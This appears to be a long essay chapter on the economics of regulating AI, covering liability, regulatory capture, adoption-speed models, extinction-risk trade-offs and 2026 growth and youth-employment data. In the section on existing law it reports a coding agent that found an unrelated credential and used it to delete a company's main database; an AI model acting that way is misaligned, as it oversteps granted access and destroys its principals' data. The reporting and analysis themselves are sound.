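In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), Thierer set out the free-market view that people should generally be free to try new technologies and business models, and that society can deal with most problems if and when they develop. He argued that anyone who wants to restrict an invention should have to make a compelling case that it would do serious harm. This is roughly the opposite of the strong precautionary principle.

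Thierer's view depends partly on the limits of what regulators can know. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that useful knowledge is scattered among many people, most of whom could not write it down for an official. Insurers, clerks and customers will discover by trial and error which tasks an AI agent does well, but a regulator who writes the rules before then has to guess. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example that Thierer could use. A law that labels insurance a "high-risk" area for AI may impose the same duties on software that reads scanned forms as on software that decides who gets paid.

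This is a strong argument against detailed rules for ordinary products, but it works less well when customers cannot discover a danger by using the product. A clerk soon notices when an agent mishandles claims, but millions of customers could be satisfied with a model without learning whether it could help someone build a pathogen. Companies may not know either until somebody tests for it, and requiring the test produces knowledge that the market would not.

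The second argument against special rules is that they can delay or prevent benefits. If a regulator approves a bad medical tool, the victims and their families will complain. If it delays a good one for a year, some patients will die who would have lived, but nobody can say which ones, and few of their relatives will blame the regulator. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore tend to delay too much. Thierer likewise warned that a society that bases policy on worst cases will miss out on the best ones.

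The bias toward delay is real, but companies are biased toward early release, since they collect the profits while other people bear many of the harms. A fair comparison should also count only the benefits that a particular rule would delay or prevent. A rule that delayed every AI product would sacrifice a great deal, but customers would lose very little if a rule only required a company to secure its test agents.

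### Costly rules and the companies that gain from them

Thierer and others also warn about regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the agency that regulates it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this was the normal result of regulation, because companies care a lot about the rules for their own industry and the public hardly notices them. AI makes the problem worse in one respect, because regulators need experts and most of the experts work for AI companies or want to.

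A company can also profit from a rule without controlling anyone. If compliance costs 20 million dollars a year, it takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns 20 billion and half the revenue of a start-up that earns 40 million. The large company may welcome the rule, even though it pays the same amount, because the rule removes a competitor.

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was damaging start-ups. Critics who want tougher regulation have a related suspicion. In *The Other AIs*, Houser (2026) thinks that talk of unprecedented danger has long helped AI companies raise money, and that a slowdown could also benefit some of them.

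A company's motives are a reason to read its proposals carefully, but they do not show that a proposal is bad. Car makers that already fit good brakes may support a law on brakes because it will hurt their rivals, but the law may still save lives. Legislators can also look at which companies would bear the cost of a rule. Winter and Bullock's reporting rule would cover only about five companies, so it could hardly put a start-up out of business. The objection applies much more strongly to a general licensing system for new models, particularly if the leading companies help to write the tests.

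### The Trump administration's version

The Trump administration combines the free-market arguments with a claim about competition. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override many state AI laws and leave regulation to existing agencies and industry standards rather than create a new agency. Trump treats AI's potential as a reason for fewer rules. According to Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, he told the United Nations in September that frontier AI should be called "super intelligence".

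The same administration has nevertheless intervened heavily when it chose to. During its dispute with Anthropic, it designated the company a supply chain risk, which barred military contractors from using Anthropic's model Claude in at least some of their work. In a discussion with the policy analyst Dean Ball, Yascha Mounk called the designation "a really extraordinary step". The government could have found another supplier instead. In June an executive order set up a nominally voluntary system for giving the government early access to leading models. Critics regard this system as licensing in practice.

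On Kapoor and Narayanan's test, these measures have the third mark, because officials acted without new legislation. They also fit poorly with permissionless innovation, because a start-up cannot plan around an official's displeasure as it can around a statute. Narayanan and Kapoor note that clear rules can even speed up adoption, citing the rapid rise in registrations of small drones after American regulators set requirements for them in 2016. Drones were also getting better and cheaper, so the rules probably explain only part of the rise. A government that refuses to legislate and then acts case by case may leave companies with less freedom and the public with less protection.

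### What existing law can reach

Existing law covers many of the mistakes that AI agents make. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent ran into a problem with a password or similar credential, found another credential in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage that held the company's main database. Any dispute over whether PocketOS, the agent's maker or the cloud provider should pay would be about contracts and carelessness, which courts understand well.

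Brinsa also reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. Otherwise, a company could blame its software. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, thinks the law can deal with many of agents' mistakes, but finds the questions harder when delegating work to an agent turns into losing control of it. Many supporters of liability would accept that limit.

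Liability also requires a victim who can show what caused the injury. That is usually possible after a car crash, but it has been very difficult with social media, where researchers still disagree about how much harm the algorithms do. And a clerk who loses a job to an AI agent that lawfully does the same work for less money has nobody to sue. Liability therefore doesn't address most of the economic change that people have in mind when they compare AI to the industrial revolution. Free-market writers would reply that competition is not an injury, which is how the law treats it for most technologies.

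### When the loss is larger than the company

Take a company worth 1 trillion dollars whose AI has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 10 trillion. A safety measure would cost 40 billion dollars and cut the chance to 1%. For society, the measure is a bargain, because one percentage point of 10 trillion is 100 billion:

0.01 × 10 trillion = 100 billion > 40 billion.

The company sees it differently. Shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, so the most that any lawsuit can cost them is 1 trillion:

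0.01 × 1 trillion = 10 billion < 40 billion.

Even if the courts work perfectly and the company is certain to lose the lawsuit, it saves 30 billion on average by skipping the measure, while society loses 60 billion. With these figures, the company will buy only safety measures that prevent at least ten dollars of harm for each dollar they cost. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It doesn't arise when the loss is 1 trillion or less, because the company would then bear all of it and make the same choice as society.

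Victims would recover even less than the calculation implies. The full $1 trillion would give them ten cents for each dollar they had lost. But much of an AI company's value comes from expected future profits, which would vanish after a disaster. If the company's chips, buildings and cash sold for $200 billion, victims would get two cents per dollar. Narayanan and Kapoor recognised the problem in 2025, writing that a careless company's eventual bankruptcy is little comfort if the company brings down civilisation first.

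Compulsory insurance could in principle correct the incentive. A fair premium for the full 10 trillion dollar loss would be 200 billion at a 2% risk and 100 billion at 1%, so the company would save money by spending 40 billion to cut the risk from 2% to 1%. But an insurer with much less than 10 trillion would also go bankrupt if the loss occurred, so it would have the same reason to ignore most of it. A government could act as the insurer, and would then have to set the premium.

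The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed another remedy in 2024, which was to let courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that might have been much worse. In the example, the company ignores $9 trillion of the possible loss, so the added percentage point of risk leaves $90 billion of average harm unpaid for. If skipping the safety measure also creates a 50% chance of a small accident that does $1 billion of damage, a court would have to add $180 billion to the bill for that accident to make the company account for the unpaid $90 billion. American courts would almost certainly refuse, since the Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm.

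The insurer and the court would also both need to estimate how likely the catastrophe was. People often prefer liability to regulation because it deals with harms that have already happened, so officials don't have to forecast future ones. Liability loses this advantage when the loss is more than any company could pay, because someone must still judge the probability in advance or else let the company ignore nine-tenths of the loss.

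## Whether faster expected growth calls for slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) shows, in an economic model, that society should sometimes adopt a new technology more slowly because it improves faster. This result counters a version of the free-market objection that restrictions delay benefits. The objection seems to get stronger the more AI promises, because if AI will make the economy grow much faster, a year without it should mean a greater loss.

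The model is about firms adopting a technology, so it applies more directly to rules about where firms may use AI than to a pause in training new models.

### A technology that may be dangerous

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Their examples include mass unemployment, disinformation that harms democracy, and cyberattacks that disrupt production. After a disaster, sectors go back to the old technology if they can, but some are stuck with the new one. The table simplifies their notation slightly.

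| Symbol | Meaning | Value in their example |
|---|---|---|
| *O*, *N* | A sector's yearly output with the old and the new technology | Equal at the start |
| *h*, *g* | Yearly growth of *O* and of *N* | 2%; either 2.6% or 3.8% |
| δ | Yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of *N* | 1 to 5, depending on the sector |
| η | Chance that a sector using the new technology cannot give it up | 0.5 |
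| μ | Current probability that the technology is dangerous, so that a disaster will come | 0.2 at the start |
| λ | Yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if the technology is dangerous | 0.05 |
| ρ | Rate at which society discounts the future | 4% a year |

People learn about the danger only by waiting. Each quiet year makes it less likely that a disaster is coming, and μ changes at the rate −λμ(1 − μ). If the probability starts at μ₀, then after *t* quiet years it is

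μ = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀).

Suppose μ₀ is 0.5 and λ is 0.1. Out of 1,000 such technologies, 500 are dangerous, and about 316 of those cause a disaster within ten years. That leaves 184 dangerous technologies and 500 harmless ones, which all look the same. The probability that any one of them is dangerous has fallen to 184/684, or about 0.27.

### Why adoption should be gradual

A sector should switch when this year's gain from the new technology exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it:

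*N* − *O* > μλη × [*O*/(ρ − *h*) + (δ − 1)*N*/(ρ − *g*)].

The left side is the extra output. On the right, μλ is the yearly chance of a disaster and η is the chance of being stuck. The bracket is the loss from being stuck, which combines the old technology's output, lost for good, with the damage beyond what the new technology produces. Dividing by ρ − *g* converts a yearly amount that grows forever into its value today. With a discount rate of 4%, a dollar a year growing at 2.6% is worth 1/0.014, or about $71.

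As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and *N*'s lead over *O* grows, so more sectors meet the condition. Those with the smallest potential damage, δ, switch first. Learning is the reason to wait, but adoption is gradual because δ differs between sectors. If it were the same everywhere, all sectors would switch at the same time.

Acemoglu and Lensman's example values give these results:

| Quiet years | Probability of danger | Best share of sectors using it, if *g* = 2.6% | Best share, if *g* = 3.8% |
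|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

These dates are only illustrations. Acemoglu and Lensman got their starting probability of 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to account for lesser disasters too.

### Why faster growth can delay adoption

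For about the first 22 years, the faster-growing technology should be used more widely than the slower-growing one, because it offers larger gains. After that it should be used less widely, and full adoption comes about 16 years later.

Suppose a sector with δ = 2 would produce 100 a year with the new technology after 30 quiet years. If that technology has grown at 2.6%, the old one would produce 84, so switching gains about 16 a year. This exceeds the expected loss of 15, so the sector should switch. If the new technology has grown at 3.8%, the old one would produce only 58, and switching gains 42 a year. But the expected loss rises to 70, so the sector should wait.

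The expected loss is so much larger because the damage grows with the technology. A sector stuck with the new technology suffers a net loss of 100 in the first year, and more every year after. The present value of those losses rises from about 7,100 at 2.6% growth to 50,000 at 3.8%. As the growth rate *g* approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption falls to zero.

Acemoglu and Lensman add that fast growth makes a short delay less important, since most of the benefits lie far in the future. This depends on the technology improving at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, which is often not true of general-purpose technologies. AI companies may need customers' money to build better models, as chipmakers needed it to build better chips. If so, slow adoption would reduce growth, and delay would do more harm than it does in the model.

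### When the result reverses

According to the abstract of the 2023 working paper, faster growth slows the best rate of adoption if damages are proportional to the technology's productivity. In the 2024 version, the damages must be "large and proportional". Damages are large if δ is at least 1, which means that after a disaster the new technology does at least as much damage as the value of what it produces. If δ is less than 1, a sector that cannot stop using the technology still produces more value than damage. Faster growth increases that surplus, and so calls for faster, though still gradual, adoption. When the size of the damage is unknown, any chance that it is large is a reason for a longer delay.

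The assumption that damages grow in proportion to benefits matters just as much. In an appendix to the working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) replaced the growing damages with fixed amounts. Faster growth then always raised the best rate of adoption, because the benefits outgrew the harm.

They think that most of the dangers people fear from AI grow with its capabilities, since a model that writes better can also write better disinformation. That seems right for cyberattacks and help with weapons, but it is less clear for unemployment. Once a clerk has lost a job to an AI agent, a better agent does not add to that loss, although it may threaten more occupations.

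The result also holds only if the growth advantage lasts more or less forever. Suppose that in the year-30 example the advantage ended after another 30 years, and the new technology then grew at 2% like the old one. The expected loss would be about 13 if the technology had been growing at 2.6% and 14 if at 3.8%. The gains would still be 16 and 42, so the sector should switch in both cases, and the net gain would be larger with the faster technology.

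Acemoglu and Lensman also have to assume that *g* is below the discount rate, because otherwise the benefits would be infinite. Their example therefore cannot represent the growth of 10% a year or more that some people expect from transformative AI. The model shows that high expected growth is not automatically a reason to adopt a technology faster, but it is weak evidence that AI in particular should spread more slowly the faster it improves.

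### Why firms adopt too early

A firm deciding whether to use the new technology considers only the damage it would bear itself, not the harm to other people, which economists call an externality. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's illustrations, a sector would cause damage of δ = 4 but bear only 2 of it. With growth of 2.6%, its firms switch after about 29 years, although waiting about 40 would be best for society.

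A tax could correct this. For each sector, the right yearly tax is the expected harm to everyone else:

μλη × (damage to society − damage to the firm) × *N*/(ρ − *g*).

For the sector above, this comes to about 19% of output after 30 quiet years and 12% after 40. The percentage falls because people become more confident that the technology is safe.

Setting a separate tax for every sector requires a lot of information. A general tax is simpler, but it cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. For example, social media companies might profit from AI-written disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. If they bear little of the damage, they will adopt before a manufacturer that would bear all of its own losses, whatever the general tax rate. A general tax can fully correct the problem only if the sectors that do the most harm also bear the most. If they bear the least, the best general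 tax prevents all sectors from adopting until a certain date, then lets them all adopt at once.

Sector-specific limits can correct the order in which sectors adopt the technology. Under what Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, sectors with low potential damage choose freely when to adopt, and the others must wait until a set date. But firms in the free sectors still adopt too early, and the rest may all adopt at once when the ban ends. Combining a tax with a sandbox works better than either alone.

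Regulators would still need to know roughly which sectors are the most dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman think this is reasonable, and cite the "high risk" categories in the proposal for the EU's AI Act. But a sector is a crude category for a general-purpose technology, as the example of software that reads insurance forms shows. Sector limits also don't address accidents inside AI companies, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

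### If people learn only through use

In the model, a disaster becomes apparent on the same schedule whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Suppose instead that the yearly rate at which this happens is proportional to use. If the initial probability of danger, μ₀, is 0.5 and the rate is 0.1 at full adoption, ten years without a disaster at 10% adoption lower that probability only to 0.475, compared with 0.27 in the original example. If nobody uses the technology, the probability stays at 0.5.

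In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), the economist Joshua Gans concluded that learning through use generally favours faster adoption, because people discover harms sooner and regulators can react to them. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers among the harms that are hard to assess without real use.

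This objection is strong for schools and offices but weak for engineered pathogens, where laboratory tests can replace real use. It also does not follow that everyone should adopt at once. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) himself recommended small experiments to find harms while people can still limit them. A trial in 20 schools could show whether AI tutors help children learn, but not what happens to wages when every employer automates.

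Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combined both kinds of learning. They studied a regulator who doesn't know exactly what a firm knows or wants, only that it knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to gamble. An adaptive speed limit protects the regulator best in the worst case. It caps how fast the technology can expand, and the regulator adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. A firm that goes slower than the cap probably has a good reason, such as bad news the regulator hasn't seen, so the regulator needn't push it to speed up. The result supports a limit that changes with the evidence, but somebody still has to decide where to set it.

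### If rivals adopt anyway

When the working paper appeared, the economist Tyler Cowen listed in Marginal Revolution's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* several considerations that favour speed. One was the existence of rival countries with worse values and less reliable safety procedures. Another was that a regulator might make AI more dangerous, for example by pushing development into open-source forms that are harder to monitor.

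Rival countries weaken the case for waiting alone mainly where the harm crosses borders. If AI tutors harm the children who use them, a country that waits protects its own children and can learn from other countries' mistakes. But when the danger is a pandemic or a loss of control of AI, a country that accounts for a tenth of the world's use gives up all of its own gains to remove perhaps a tenth of the danger.

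Companies face a similar problem. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms race to build human-level AI once the number of competitors passes a critical level, even though they expect its arrival to leave them worse off. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Li Gan, 2026) models three leading companies as AI goes from automating coding to surpassing human experts. If they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the risk is about 4%. If only one company slows to the common pace, its rivals slow down part of the way, and the risk falls much less.

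Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not from data, and fitted his model to them. The model is more useful for showing how each company can have good reasons to race even when all of them would prefer a slower pace.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a dollar of damage cancels a dollar of output, however rich people are. This is reasonable for cyberattacks but strange for extinction, because no one would be left to benefit from the output. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) compares growth directly with the risk of death.

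In Jones's simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society should use it until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. For Americans today, a year of life is worth roughly $250,000, or about 6 years of average consumption at about $40,000 a year. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need of extra goods (Jones 2025).

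How quickly the value of a year of life rises depends on risk aversion, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its appeal. If γ is 1, consumption must increase 55-fold before the value reaches 10, so society should use the AI for 40 years and accept a total extinction risk of 33%. If γ is 2, consumption need only increase by 57%, and society should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, growth divided by risk is 5, which is below the current value of 6, so society should not use the AI at all under either value of γ.

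In a richer model, Jones considered a single gamble. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking for each prize.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Unlike in Acemoglu and Lensman's main case, faster growth never lowers the acceptable risk here, because extinction is equally bad for people alive today no matter how productive the AI was. But when γ is 2 or more, faster growth hardly raises the acceptable risk either, and even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only a few percent. Jones also suspects that the AI most able to raise living standards is the most likely to be dangerous. The results in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) are likewise extremely sensitive to risk aversion.

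Longer lives affect the case for slower adoption far more than greater wealth does. People who would otherwise die of cancer may reasonably accept some risk of dying from AI instead. Jones assumes that 1% of people die each year without advanced AI and that a successful AI would halve this. A year's delay would then add 0.5 percentage points to each person's chance of dying, so it would have to lower the risk of extinction by about the same amount to be justified on survival grounds alone.

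This is the best argument for faster adoption in any of these models, but it has two weak points. If a safer, specialised medical AI could halve the death rate, the riskier system would add only growth, and the acceptable risk would fall back to a few percent. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. He acknowledges that many people consider the first worse, because extinction would also prevent all future generations.

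### Spending on safety

Society may not have to choose between growth and safety if money can reduce the danger. In Jones's 2025 model, society should spend more on safety when growth is faster, because richer people have more to lose. If AI raises the value of an average American's remaining life from $10 million to $15 million, the best level of spending rises from 15.8% of GDP to 20.2%. Giving future generations as much weight as the present one raises it from 15.8% to 29.5%.

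Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The comparison shows that people will accept large economic losses to avoid a fairly small chance of death, at least once the danger is obvious. Jones does not claim that the response to Covid was the right size.

But the best amount to spend falls to zero if spending is only a fifth as effective as Jones assumes, and extra time can also be wasted. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a slower company has more time for safety research but also runs already dangerous models for longer. If the research achieves nothing, the delay only adds risk.

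In Gan's example, a company's safety research must make its final model about 57 times less dangerous before a rival catches up, which means halving the danger nearly six times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all of the company's computing power, the research takes about 17 months, and the company has 30. The company can succeed only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

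## What economic data would show a transformation

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model and in Jones's, AI's effect on growth is an assumption, ranging from a fraction of a percentage point to 10% a year. Economists can also look for that effect in official statistics. A lawmaker who wants evidence before acting may find growth or employment figures more convincing than an AI company's forecast, but the figures have to arrive in time to affect the decision.

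### How fast an economy would have to grow

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years and is 22% larger after a decade. At 30% a year, it doubles in about 2.6 years and is almost 14 times as large after a decade.

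The threshold of 30% annual growth has some basis in history, since world economic growth rose roughly tenfold between the centuries before industrialisation and the twentieth century. But that rise took well over a hundred years. British output grew by only about 2% a year in the early nineteenth century, so an economist using this threshold would have missed the industrial revolution. Slower growth is therefore only weak evidence against a transformation, though 30% growth would be overwhelming evidence of one.

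Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for earlier signs of a singularity, a point after which improvements in computing and AI make growth accelerate sharply. This depends mainly on how easily firms can substitute computers for people, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, capital's share of income rises as computers improve. If it is below 1, labour's share rises instead, because the work that only people can do becomes the bottleneck.

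*Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 1.25, labour is constant, and technology makes capital 10% more effective each year. The ratio of capital's income to labour's is then proportional to effective capital raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ, or 0.2. If capital starts with a third of all income, its share reaches half after about 36 years, when capital is 32 times as effective and the ratio has doubled. Output growth rises from 3.3% to 5% a year, even if firms buy no extra machines and technology advances at a constant pace. With a σ of 0.8, the same technology would cut capital's share to 17% and growth to 1.7%.

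Nordhaus derived six tests from his model, including whether productivity growth was speeding up and whether capital's share of income was heading towards 100%. Four of the six pointed away from a singularity, including productivity growth, which was slowing. Capital's share was rising, but so slowly that he did not expect a singularity before 2100. His data predate the current AI boom and would not have revealed a future jump in σ. The old trend is a poor guide if a new kind of AI agent can suddenly do work that only people could do before.

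### Other signs

Total factor productivity is the output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Suppose output grows by 4% in a year, capital by 6% and hours worked by 0.5%. If capital receives 40% of income and labour 60%, capital accounts for 2.4 percentage points of the growth and labour for 0.3. The remaining 1.3 points are growth in total factor productivity. Total factor productivity is a better test of AI's economic effect than output alone, because building a data centre adds to output even if nobody finds a good use for it.

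Investment rises before productivity does, but it mostly reflects what companies expect. British investors lost a lot of money on railways in the 1840s, but the railways still transformed the country.

Interest rates also depend on expectations. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. In the standard model, the interest rate after inflation is

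*r* = ρ + γ*g*,

where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, γ is the risk aversion in Jones's model, and *g* is expected growth in consumption. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that low long-term rates showed that markets did not expect transformative AI soon. They pointed out that fear of extinction would raise rates too, because there is little point in saving for a future that may not come. A jump in rates would therefore not tell lawmakers whether investors expected riches or disaster, and it might only reflect government borrowing.

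Surveys of adoption can exaggerate how much AI has changed the economy. Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 67% of French firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI early in the year, but only 31% of those users, or about a fifth of all the firms, had already seen productivity gains.

Hours of use are more informative. Suppose half of all workers use AI for two hours of a 40-hour week and get twice as much done in those hours. AI then affects 2.5% of working time and raises national output by about 2.5%. If the gain builds up over five years, it adds half a percentage point a year to growth.

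### Why the gains arrive late

American power companies began selling electricity in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories at the end of the century. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines to suit the work and build lighter, single-storey factories.

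David was answering a puzzle the economist Robert Solow posed in 1987, when he saw computers "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s. The delay fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow diffusion, but it also means that low productivity growth early on is weak evidence of how large the eventual change will be.

Measured productivity may fall before it rises, a pattern described in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a year, and the firm takes ten of them off production to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to 90 units, and productivity seems to have dropped by 10%. The ten workers are producing something valuable, but statisticians do not count most training and reorganisation as investment. A few years later the same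 100 workers produce 115 units, and productivity seems to have leapt because nobody recorded the earlier investment. The paper adjusts for such hidden investment in computers and software, and estimates that American total factor productivity in 2017 was about 16% above the official level.

The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI because of disappointing productivity figures. But people can also use it to explain away any disappointing figures, since a useless technology would produce the same dip. To tell a useful technology from a useless one, economists need separate evidence that firms are retraining staff and reorganising work.

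### How long a change takes to show

Even without these delays, random variation would hide a modest change. Suppose productivity normally grows by 2% a year, and the yearly figure varies around that trend with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The average of *n* years then has a standard error of 1/√*n* points. A common rule treats a rise as real once it exceeds two standard errors. For a rise of Δ points, that takes

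*n* = (2/Δ)² years.

A one-point rise therefore takes about four years to show, and a half-point rise about sixteen. Even then, the chance of passing the test is only 50%, because random variation is as likely to lower the measured average as to raise it. Waiting until the expected rise is three standard errors increases the chance to about 84%.

| Rise in yearly growth | Years for a 50% chance of detection | Years for an 84% chance | Extra output after the shorter wait |
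|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 64 | 144 | 17% |
| 0.5 points | 16 | 36 | 8% |
| 1 point | 4 | 9 | 4% |
| 2 points | 1 | 2¼ | 2% |

The same arithmetic applies to the claim that ordinary growth since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 proves AI is overrated. Four years of exactly average growth would be good evidence against a rise of more than one percentage point, but very weak evidence against a rise of half a point.

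### The American economy in 2026

American growth was strong in the third quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put it at an annual rate of 4.3%, which is how much the economy would grow in a year at that quarter's pace. In December, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported the fastest rise in output per hour since 2020. The investment figures in the table are first estimates from Wiseman's *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026).

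| Measure | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Output (GDP) | Up 4.3% at an annual rate |
| Output per hour, businesses outside farming | Up 4.9% at an annual rate; up 2.4% on a year earlier |
| Labour's share of those businesses' output | 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947 |
| Business investment, excluding housing | Up 12.7% at an annual rate |
| Investment in information processing equipment | Up 37.4% at an annual rate |
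| Investment in software | Up 9.6% at an annual rate |

A single quarter of fast growth proves little about whether AI is transforming the economy. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that growth was only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, and *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) cites a forecast of 2.9% for the next quarter. Statisticians also revise their figures. They first put third-quarter growth at 3.4% and later raised it above 4%, so a law that took effect when growth passed 4% would have applied in November but not in October.

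Output per hour has risen by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. If the yearly figures vary by one point and economists know the old trend exactly, as in the example above, this rise of 0.8 points over almost seven years just exceeds two standard errors. If they must estimate the old trend from the twelve earlier years, the rise is only about 1.7 standard errors. Part of the rise also came before ChatGPT, and 2.3% is hardly above the 2.2% average since 1947. American productivity has recovered from a bad decade, and AI may be helping, but a new industrial revolution isn't needed to explain these figures.

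AI's contribution to growth through investment is much clearer. The boom has raised spending on equipment and buildings. However, Rainey (2026) notes in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that surging imports of AI-related goods such as chips held growth back, and that data centres crowded out home building. Companies would be expected to invest this way if they believed AI would be transformative, whether or not they were right.

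Of these signs, the fall in labour's share fits Nordhaus's model best. After inflation, hourly pay rose by only 0.7% over the year, much less than output per hour. But labour's share had been falling for about two decades before ChatGPT, and economists blame globalisation, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable firms as well as automation.

### Evidence from jobs

Data on particular groups of workers can reveal a change that national averages hide. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied monthly records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covered 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks AI could affect.

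Among workers aged 22–25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% after November 2022, while in the other three groups it grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The study is known for this gap, which was 15% a year earlier. Firms mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them. The declines were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by 6%.

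Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. High interest rates are another possible cause, but the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. *You're (not) Hired*, published by the US Census Bureau, attributes up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment to monetary policy. It also finds that their hiring dropped abruptly around ChatGPT's release. That timing counts slightly against the AI explanation, because few firms could have reorganised their work so quickly.

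*Generative AI*, a French study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris, found a similar pattern. It combined administrative records of hiring and departures from January 2019 to March 2026 with a survey of firms' use of AI, and used a language model to rate how much of each occupation's work AI could do. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Permanent hires of people aged 21–29 had fallen by 28.3% since November 2022 in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed. The gap was smaller at older ages.

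These figures sound worse than the American employment figures, but they measure hiring. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, young people's departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least. A group of firms that used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100 would now hire 72 and lose 77, so their young workforce would shrink by only five a year. This helps explain why total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. Young people looking for a first job would still have 28 fewer openings.

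Together the studies make it likely that AI has already reduced opportunities for some young people, although neither establishes by how much. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concluded that research could not yet determine AI's total effect on jobs across the economy, because too little time had passed and firms' use of AI was still modest.

### Acemoglu's forecast of small gains

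Daron Acemoglu predicted in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise American total factor productivity by no more than about 0.7% over ten years. His calculation multiplies three numbers. AI could affect about 20% of the economy's tasks, firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years, and doing so would cut the cost of each by about 15%:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 0.007.

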